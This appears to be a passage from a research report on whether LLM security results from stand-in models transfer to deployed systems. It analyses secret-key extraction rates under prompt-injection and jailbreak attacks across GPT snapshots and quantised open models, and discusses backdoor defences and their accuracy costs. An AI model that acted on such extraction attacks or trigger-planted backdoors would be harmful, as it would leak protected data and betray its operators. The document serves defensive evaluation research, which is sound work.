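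At least one paper did say only that. It described a method for detecting waves of hateful tweets, in which a language model answers a series of questions about each tweet before deciding whether it is hateful. Evertz and colleagues re-implemented the method and ran it with three OpenAI models. In the table, precision is the share of flagged tweets that were hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the model flagged.

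| Measure | gpt-4-0613 | gpt-4-0125-preview | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 82.05% | 41.03% | 61.54% |
| Precision | 87.07% | 95.52% | 88.07% |
| Accuracy | 88.70% | 77.16% | 82.45% |

In their conference talk, Evertz and colleagues describe this as a difference of up to 12% in accuracy, but the change in recall matters more to anyone relying on the filter. The percentages fit a test set of 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful. If that is right, gpt-4-0613 missed 28 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 19 others, while gpt-4-0125-preview missed 92 and wrongly flagged 3.

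The newer models seem to use a narrower definition of hate. GPT-4.1 classified one tweet abusing an unvaccinated person as toxic but not hateful, because it didn't incite violence or hatred, whereas the dataset's annotators had labelled it as hate. Part of the fall in recall therefore comes from differing definitions, and Evertz and colleagues think better prompts could probably correct it.

The example is also limited because it compares three related models rather than three snapshots of one. Evertz and colleagues list gpt-4-0125-preview as a version of GPT-4 Turbo in their next experiment, and GPT-4.1 is a separate, later model. The result still shows what can happen when a reader sees "GPT-4" in a paper and picks whichever available model has a similar name.

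### Ten snapshots and a secret key

The next experiment does compare snapshots that share a name. Evertz and colleagues put a secret key in a model's hidden instructions, told the model to keep it confidential, and tried to extract it. They made about 1,000 attempts on each snapshot, divided evenly among 16 types of attack, including prompt injections and jailbreaks.

| Model name | ASR for each snapshot, oldest first |
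|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% (November 2023), 16.11% (January 2024) |
| GPT-4 | 9.56% (March 2023), 8.05% (June 2023) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% (November 2023), 2.13% (January 2024), 2.31% (April 2024) |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% (May 2024), 0.10% (August 2024), 0.20% (November 2024) |

The January snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key more than three times as often as the November one. Someone who had tested the confidentiality instruction on the older snapshot and assumed the result held for the newer one would have overstated the instruction's robustness by 11.5 points. This model gap between two systems with the same name is much too large to be chance. Jiang and Pan tested MetaDefense on a GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot from November 2023, so their result may not hold even for the next version of that model.

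Evertz and colleagues describe the other differences as smaller but still notable. That seems too strong for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, because differences of that size could easily arise by chance in 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o's fall from about ten successes to one or two is harder to attribute to chance, though it makes little practical difference. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found statistical tests of variation in the ASR in only about 5% of the jailbreak papers it reviewed.

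Combining 16 types of attack into one figure can also hide a failure, as the average for TAR did. An overall ASR of 4.63% could mean that every type works occasionally, or that one type works 74% of the time and the other 15 never do. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reproduced 30 published attacks under identical conditions, found that ASR on a single model could range from 0% to 94% depending on the attack. The attacks were also static, so a snapshot may have done well only because OpenAI had already trained it against well-known attacks.

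### Compressed copies of open models

Open models don't change behind an interface, but they circulate in many compressed copies. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. *Quantisation* compresses the model by rounding its weights to numbers with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card.

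Storing weights in fewer bits makes them less precise. A 2-bit number can take only four values. If the four values available to a group of weights are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, a weight of 0.19 becomes 0.1. With 8 bits there are 256 values over the same range, so the rounding error is at most about 0.001.

Evertz and colleagues repeated the secret-key test on three open models at different levels of quantisation. They took the copies from Ollama, a program for running models, and from TheBloke, an account that publishes compressed models on the Hugging Face website. The table gives the ASR.

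| Bits per weight | CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | Llama 2 7B, Ollama | Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.52% | 67.35% | 1.61% | 13.88% | 32.33% |
| 3 | 40.95% | 70.41% | 8.05% | 17.35% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 15.49% | 58.16% | 4.02% | 29.59% | 16.87% |
| 5 | 18.61% | 62.24% | 6.04% | 25.51% | 18.37% |
| 6 | 15.69% | 61.22% | 6.64% | 7.24% | 11.35% |
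| 8 | 14.29% | 63.27% | 5.73% | 6.64% | 10.04% |
| Not quantised | 18.21% | 19.39% | 6.14% | 11.22% | 21.18% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily quantised models appear more vulnerable. That fits CodeLlama from Ollama and, roughly, Llama 3.1, although the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 was only half as vulnerable as the original. It doesn't fit Llama 2, whose 2-bit copy from Ollama had the lowest attack success rate in the table, perhaps because rounding damaged the model so badly that it often couldn't repeat the key. The Llama 2 copies from TheBloke were most vulnerable at 4 bits.

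The source of the copy sometimes mattered more than the number of bits. At 8 bits, attacks on CodeLlama succeeded 14% of the time on the copy from Ollama and 63% on the copy from TheBloke. Rounding to 8 bits barely changes the weights, so it is unlikely to have caused the higher figure. The two packages probably differed in some other way, such as the template that marks where the model's instructions end.

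The paper reports 1,000 attempts per configuration, but 11 of the 14 figures for TheBloke match whole numbers of successes out of 98 (63.27%, for example, is 62 out of 98), so those runs probably had only 98 attempts. Even with 98 attempts, the difference between the two 8-bit copies of CodeLlama is far too large to be chance, but the difference between the two unquantised copies of Llama 2 could be.

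A stand-in described only as "CodeLlama 7B" could therefore have an attack success rate (ASR) anywhere between 14% and 70% under the same attacks, depending on the version. Two groups could disagree about a defence only because they downloaded different versions.

### What the counts support

The audit's 47.2%, or 34 of the 72 papers, covers much more than papers that test a defence on a small model and wrongly claim that it works on a large one. Many of the 72 papers propose attacks or use language models to examine code, and test no defence. The guidelines also count generalising from one level of quantisation to another, or from a model's programming interface to its website. The totals don't show how many of the 34 papers made a claim about a defence on a deployed system.

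The label means that a paper didn't contain enough evidence for its conclusion, not that the conclusion was false. In 2023, researchers showed that jailbreaks developed on open models also worked on commercial ones. If they had claimed this without testing it, they would have committed the surrogate fallacy even though the claim was true. To find out how often such claims fail, someone would have to repeat the flagged papers' tests on the models they made claims about. Outsiders can't easily do that, because Evertz and colleagues cite all 72 papers but deliberately don't say which of them had which pitfall. This protects individual researchers from blame, but it also leaves them with no public label to contest, which may be why there has been little visible reply.

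The experiments don't fill this gap, because they mostly vary the version or the compression of a model. Evertz and colleagues also present them as an example of the surrogate fallacy, saying the results show that findings don't necessarily transfer to other models, "particular larger" ones. It is well supported that findings don't always transfer, but the experiments can't isolate the effect of size, because the open models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters and OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the others.

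None of the experiments trained a defence such as SecAlign into models of different sizes. The closest they came was instructing both a small model and a large one to keep the key secret. Llama 3.1 revealed the key in 21% of attempts and the latest GPT-4o snapshot in 0.2%, so a tester who used Llama as a stand-in would have been much too pessimistic about GPT-4o. But neither model was tested without the instruction, so GPT-4o may follow it better, or may resist these attacks better regardless of its instructions.

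Evertz and colleagues are careful to describe the experiments as illustrations of what can go wrong. They also call the results lower bounds, which is harder to accept because they chose the examples and several pairs of snapshots showed no clear difference. The typical effect of an unidentified version could well be smaller than in their most striking results.

### Later audits

Reviews of other research suggest that missing version details are also common outside security. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) examined 286 papers published between 2022 and 2025 at three of the eight conferences in the earlier audit. About 92% named the model, but only 16.43% gave the exact version. Because the venues and years overlap, the two findings are not fully independent.

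*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) coded 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. Seven of them gave a dated snapshot or an equally precise identifier. In 35, at least one tested model family already had a successor on the day of publication, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the 40 by hand for variety, without a second reviewer, so the proportions don't describe the field as a whole.

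By contrast, *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) found the specific model version in 65 of the 69 research tasks in which a language model had helped. Different definitions of a version may explain much of the contrast, since Korn and colleagues didn't accept a label like "gpt-3.5" and a more lenient reviewer might. None of these reviews counts surrogate claims, so they neither confirm nor update the 47.2%.

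Even an exact identifier can be wrong. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of access to commercial models, which often operate in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services by fingerprinting, which infers a model's identity from its answers to chosen questions, and 11 failed. Fingerprinting is probabilistic, and the other 14 services may be better or worse. On safety tests, some endpoints scored lower for harmfulness than the official model, and others scored nearly twice as high. A researcher who bought access this way could, in good faith, report the snapshot they requested but publish an ASR for a different model.

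Benchmark designers face the same problem. Some attacks in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) were optimised by repeatedly querying a particular model, which puts that model at an unfair disadvantage if it is later tested. The next version will exclude such models, identifying them by checkpoint (the saved weights) instead of by the name a provider serves them under.

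## Measuring a stand-in's error and stating what the result supports

Evertz and colleagues could count claims about untested models but not measure how wrong those claims were. Measuring that error requires running the same test on both the stand-in and the model it represents. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) made this kind of comparison in *TARE* for defences against *backdoors*. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever a chosen trigger, such as a rare word or a small white square in a photo, appears in the input. The defences change the model's weights to remove the backdoor, but most also make the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks.

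### A twin without the poison

Papers on these defences usually report how much accuracy the poisoned model loses. That figure combines the loss from removing the backdoor with the loss the defence would cause in any model. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a twin of each poisoned model, using the same settings and random seed but the original version of each poisoned example, and ran the identical defence on both. The benchmark software behind their main results does not allow training without any poison, so the training data for those twins included up to ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor.

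They call the twin's loss the *tare*, after the weight of the empty container that a shopkeeper subtracts. If Q is accuracy and D is the defence, then

reported cost = [Q(twin) − Q(D(twin))] + remainder.

Subtracting the clean twin's loss of accuracy from the poisoned model's leaves the loss the defence causes because of the poisoning. In tests on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on clean images lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 1.01 points and the twin's by 0.13. A defence called SAU lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 1.39 points and the twin's by 2.70, so someone who ran it on a clean model would have lost more accuracy than the reported 1.39 points.

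The twins also exposed a fault in the benchmark, which shows that a stand-in with the right architecture and data can still give misleading results if its training is cut short. For three of the benchmark's 16 attacks, the settings lowered the learning rate only after 100 passes through the data, which is when training ended, so the models never went through the final, finer stage. Fine-tuning supplied some of the missing training and appeared to make the models more accurate. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule for one of these attacks, three defences went from raising the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points to lowering it by 0.78. Two of the 48 defence papers they read in full had based a claim of no accuracy loss on the affected models.

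### Llama-3.2-3B in place of Qwen2.5-7B

A company that receives a suspicious model usually doesn't have the poisoned examples, so it can't build the twin. Xu and colleagues measured the error in the tare if the company used a different clean model instead. In one comparison, Llama-3.2-3B stood in for Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the points each clean model lost on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Pruning means switching off a share of the model's internal units. The error is Qwen's loss minus Llama's.

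| Defence setting | Qwen's loss | Llama's loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.00003 | 5.22 | 6.60 | −1.38 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.00004 | 7.20 | 8.80 | −1.60 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.00005 | 9.83 | 12.30 | −2.47 |
| Pruning 20% | 12.40 | 13.00 | −0.60 |
| Pruning 40% | 23.65 | 24.07 | −0.42 |

Llama lost more than Qwen in every setting, with a mean error of −1.29 points, so it made the defences look more damaging than they were on Qwen. The loss on Llama was about a quarter larger for fine-tuning but 5% larger or less for pruning, so subtracting 1.29 points from the next loss measured on Llama would not reliably correct it. The five settings rank in the same order on both models, and Xu and colleagues think comparisons across model families support only that kind of conclusion.

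Mistral-7B would have been a far worse stand-in. Under the same defence, a clean Mistral-7B lost 26.0 points and a clean Qwen lost 7.7, an error of about −18. Mistral-7B is much closer to Qwen2.5-7B in size than Llama-3.2-3B is, so a tester who matched parameter counts would have chosen the worse stand-in. Four clean Qwen models that Xu and colleagues had trained independently with the same recipe gave errors between −0.5 and +3.0 points when each replaced the twin. That test used its own settings, so the range isn't strictly comparable with Llama's error, but it suggests that some of the error comes from ordinary variation between training runs.

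The Llama result is weak evidence because its five settings cover only two kinds of defence and damage the models too much for practical use. Xu and colleagues call their language-model work exploratory and base no claims on it.

The MMLU comparison also measures lost ability, not robustness. MMLU is a fixed exam, so both models answer the same questions and their scores can be compared directly. Robustness depends on the worst input an attacker can find, and a search may come close to the worst case on one model but fall far short of it on the other. A one-point error on MMLU therefore doesn't imply a one-point error in attack success rate. The small and large versions of Meta-SecAlign differed by 26 points under the same attack.

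The twin design could still help in tests of robustness if the tester runs the same attacks on each model with and without the defence. Suppose a defence lowers the attack success rate from 60% to 20% on the stand-in and from 30% to 10% on the deployed model. The defence prevents two thirds of successful attacks on both models, so the stand-in predicted the relative reduction exactly. But the success rate fell by 40 percentage points on the stand-in and only 20 on the deployed model, so the stand-in overstated the absolute reduction by a factor of two. A tester has to choose which measure to use before calling a stand-in accurate, and needs the success rates without the defence to make that choice.

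### What more attempts can fix

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts on a defended stand-in and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.95%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the attack succeeds less than about 3% of the time. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 1,000 attempts with no successes would lower it to about 0.3%.

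An attack success rate of 3% matters if the attacker can keep trying, because another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. So even if 100 attempts all fail, the test can't rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that the defence is this weak.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the 100 attempts are ten rewordings of each of ten prompts, and the rewordings of a prompt always succeed or fail together, they count as only ten attempts, and the bound rises to 26%.

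*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used 300 attempts for each safeguard, an ordinary sample size. The attack success rate on the undefended model was 74%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 79%. A separate guard model cut the rate to 3%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. With five of the other six safeguards, the rate stayed within the undefended model's interval, so the test could not distinguish them from no defence. More attempts would narrow that interval.

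In the same experiment, the language model that graded the answers refused to grade 240 of the 8,003. Counting those as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 points for each defence, and a larger sample would not have removed that error.

The 3% bound holds for one attack on one stand-in. Another 10,000 attempts of the same kind would tighten it but add no information about other attacks or other models, including the deployed one. For example, the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 5% to 96% on the same 80 cases when the attack changed.

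Measuring the model gap takes many attack attempts on both systems. In the invented example from the start of this report, a defence stops 45% of attacks on the stand-in and 30% on the deployed system. The 95% interval around that 15-point gap runs from about 2 to 28 points with 100 attempts on each system, and from about 11 to 19 points with 1,000 on each.

### Six premises behind one inference

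"It worked on the stand-in, so it will protect the deployed system" leaves most of its premises unstated.

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The test counted the right outcome | Scores that people have checked by hand, and the same attacks on an undefended copy |
| No attacker within the threat model could do much better | Adaptive attacks, with white-box access if possible, and the worst result of several runs |
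| The owner would install the same defence | The original code and weights, or a comparison of the rebuilt defence with the original |
| The defence would affect the deployed model as it affected the stand-in | Results on several different models, and at least one on the deployed model |
| The rest of the deployed system would not weaken the defence | A test of the whole system, with its filters, tools and instructions |
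| The system will not change before someone relies on the result | A dated snapshot, and a new test after each important change |

If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 53% chance that all six were true. The conclusion could still be correct if one premise were false, because errors can cancel, but the stand-in result would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

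The premises about the deployed model and the system around it have the least published evidence, and outsiders usually can't check them without the owner's help.

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) explain why those two premises are hard to do without. They write a system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it (instructions, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context in which people use it. In their example, two medical systems with identical weights receive a question about a drug interaction. One passes the question straight to the model, which answers at once. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it answers. Because the weights are identical, testing them alone can't reveal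 this difference.

Their experiment also suggests that the same scaffolding can affect models differently. They collected 180 conversations from three models under four sets of instructions, one of which told the model to help users check its answers. Raters who didn't know which instructions a model had received scored this help from 0 to 2. These instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets. With about 15 conversations per combination of model and instructions, the experiment could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o, but the contrast with Claude is large.

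None of this involved an attacker, so it is only indirect evidence about defences. It is most relevant to defences that consist of added text, such as the warning that protected Gemini in Google DeepMind's tests. Such a defence may not carry over easily to another model, even though it doesn't touch the weights, because models differ in how they act on the text.

Leaving out the surrounding system can also make a deployed product look weaker than it is, because a jailbreak that gets past a model's training may still be blocked by a filter. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier jailbreak studies reported high success rates after testing models without the rest of the deployment pipeline.

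### A break proves more than a pass

One attack that gets the deployed service to do what its defence was meant to prevent is enough to show that the service has a weakness, whatever the score on a stand-in. But the claim that no attack works covers every possible attack within the threat model, including those nobody has thought of yet. A better score on a local model can't establish that claim even for the local model, and it supports the claim about the deployed service only if the other premises also hold.

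A single successful attack counts only if the attacker stayed within the threat model and the answer was harmful, which a person should check because automatic graders make mistakes. One success is also weak evidence of how often the attack works, and the owner may have fixed the fault by the time anyone reads about it. One success in 10,000 attempts matters a great deal if it reveals a master password, but very little if it produces a rude poem.

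The reason an attack worked on a stand-in affects how likely it is to work on the deployed system. The injection that beat Prompt Sandwiching might work on any model that can carry out two tasks in a row. But an attack that exploits a mistake in one group's re-implementation may fail against the original defence. The tester can often check by sending the same attack to the deployed system. If it works, the weakness is confirmed. If it fails, a different attack might still work.

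### Why test on open models at all

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a 2025 position paper, argues for using open models and for putting reproducible research ahead of record success rates against commercial products in academic work. Open weights allow white-box attacks, which measure a defence most accurately, and they let a second group repeat the test and compare a new defence with an old one under the same conditions. The paper recommends splitting the problem into smaller, measurable parts, with shared benchmarks and public leaderboards, and accepts that a single study need not cover the whole problem.

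On this view, researchers should study the open model itself, and it doesn't have to represent a commercial system. PixelDefend supports this view because two groups rebuilt it and broke it in different ways. If a company had kept the same defence inside a closed service, outsiders might have seen only that the old attacks no longer worked.

Open access is not enough, though. According to the same paper, automatic attacks on language models were still weaker than human attackers in early 2025, so tests on open models probably overestimated robustness too. A leaderboard with a fixed set of attacks would also reward defences that happen to stop those attacks. And testing a small model with full access gives an accurate result for that model, which may not be the system that needs protecting.

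Vishwarupe and colleagues consider a similar objection, that only tests of the model by itself are cheap and comparable enough to be useful. They agree that comparison matters, but reply that convenience doesn't make a test valid for a claim about deployment. As a compromise, they propose standardising the scaffolding as well, so that every group tests its models with the same instructions and tools. This would make tests more realistic while keeping them comparable, though a standard scaffold would still be a stand-in for the many that companies use.

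The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different conclusions. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) matches each kind of evidence with the strongest claim it can support. A few chosen examples show that something is feasible in those cases. Tests in a recorded, repeatable environment show that a system works on the projects sampled. Observation of real users supports conclusions about that deployment. The survey adds that more realistic evidence isn't better for every purpose, since a large benchmark can compare two systems more precisely than a small deployment can. An open stand-in is the right place to test which of two defences better resists a given attack on a given model.

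### Better evidence

Testing on several stand-ins is the easiest improvement. A tester who used only Llama in place of Qwen would not have known that the defence's drawbacks varied so much between models, and adding Mistral would have shown this. Ideally, the stand-ins should include several sizes from one family and several families at one size, so that the tester can see how size and family each affect the result. Disagreement between stand-ins is more informative than agreement, because three small open models may give the same result only because they are all small, or because none has had a large company's safety training.

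A spot check on the deployed system directly tests whether results from the stand-in carry over. Outsiders can run one when the defence is a filter or an added instruction, because they can add either to both systems. The sample should include attacks that failed on the stand-in as well as those that succeeded, or the tester will miss those that work only on the deployed system.

It also helps to compare the results case by case. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for successive versions of a system:

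D = Pr[ g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x) ].

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the two versions' outcomes for request x, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. D is the share of requests for which these outcomes differ. The same calculation would work for a stand-in and a deployed system. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed on each system but none succeeds on both, the success rates match even though the systems differ on 40 attacks. D doesn't detect changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness too.

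Only the model's owner can run the spot check for a defence that has to be trained into the model. Even one such result would be valuable, because nothing an outsider does with open models can replace it.

A spot check is useful later only if readers know which version the tester used. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five described versions that customers could hold fixed, and only two published a central list of which version each general name pointed to. Seven published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report.

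*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reached the same conclusion about 13 developers and hosting companies. It also found that endpoints serving DeepSeek V3 differed, and outsiders could not trace the differences to a cause. These reviews show that outsiders have to rely on a company's word that it serves the model it tested, not that any company served a different one. A tester can still record the exact version name, the dates, the settings and the full responses, which would at least let someone notice later that the system's behaviour had changed.

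Companies' terms of service can discourage even these checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that might deter outside testers. They propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest, which would make spot checks safer for the people who run them. To test defences inside a closed model, outsiders would still need the owner to give them deeper access or run the test for them.

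Regulators face the same problem when a company updates a model it has already tested, because the old version becomes a stand-in for the new one. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI set duties on documentation, monitoring and the reporting of updates. According to Abraham and Bucknall, such frameworks often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without making clear when it requires disclosure or a new evaluation. They suggest three triggers: a change in the model's capabilities, a measured shift in its behaviour, and the replacement of a component such as a safety classifier. The component trigger would cover changes that don't alter the model's weights, which rules about models can easily miss. A statistic like D could measure the shift in behaviour, but someone would still have to decide how large a shift is acceptable.

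Narrowing a claim requires no extra resources or permission. For example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested three small open models with 50 prompts, and it states that the results can't establish what would happen on deployed systems or provide a general ranking of attacks. It also reports that nobody repeated the full experiment to see how much the results varied, so it makes no claim of statistical significance.

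Under *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, evaluators should record an upper bound on any risk that remains unknown or state that they can't give one, and should never treat that risk as zero. For misuse, the result holds only for the version and the amount of attacking effort tested, because attackers respond to the system's controls. A paper that tested only a stand-in can apply the rule on unknown risk by listing the gap between the stand-in and the deployed model as "not measured", since many readers will assume there is no gap if the paper doesn't mention one.

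A claim that follows these rules, for a hypothetical defence, might read: "On this dated 8-billion-parameter model, the defence lowered the success rate of an adaptive attack from 80% to 35%, with up to 500 queries for each of 200 cases. The worst of five runs reached 42%. We used the inventors' own weights. We did not test larger models or any commercial service." This claim is narrower than "our defence protects AI assistants", but another group could check every part of it.
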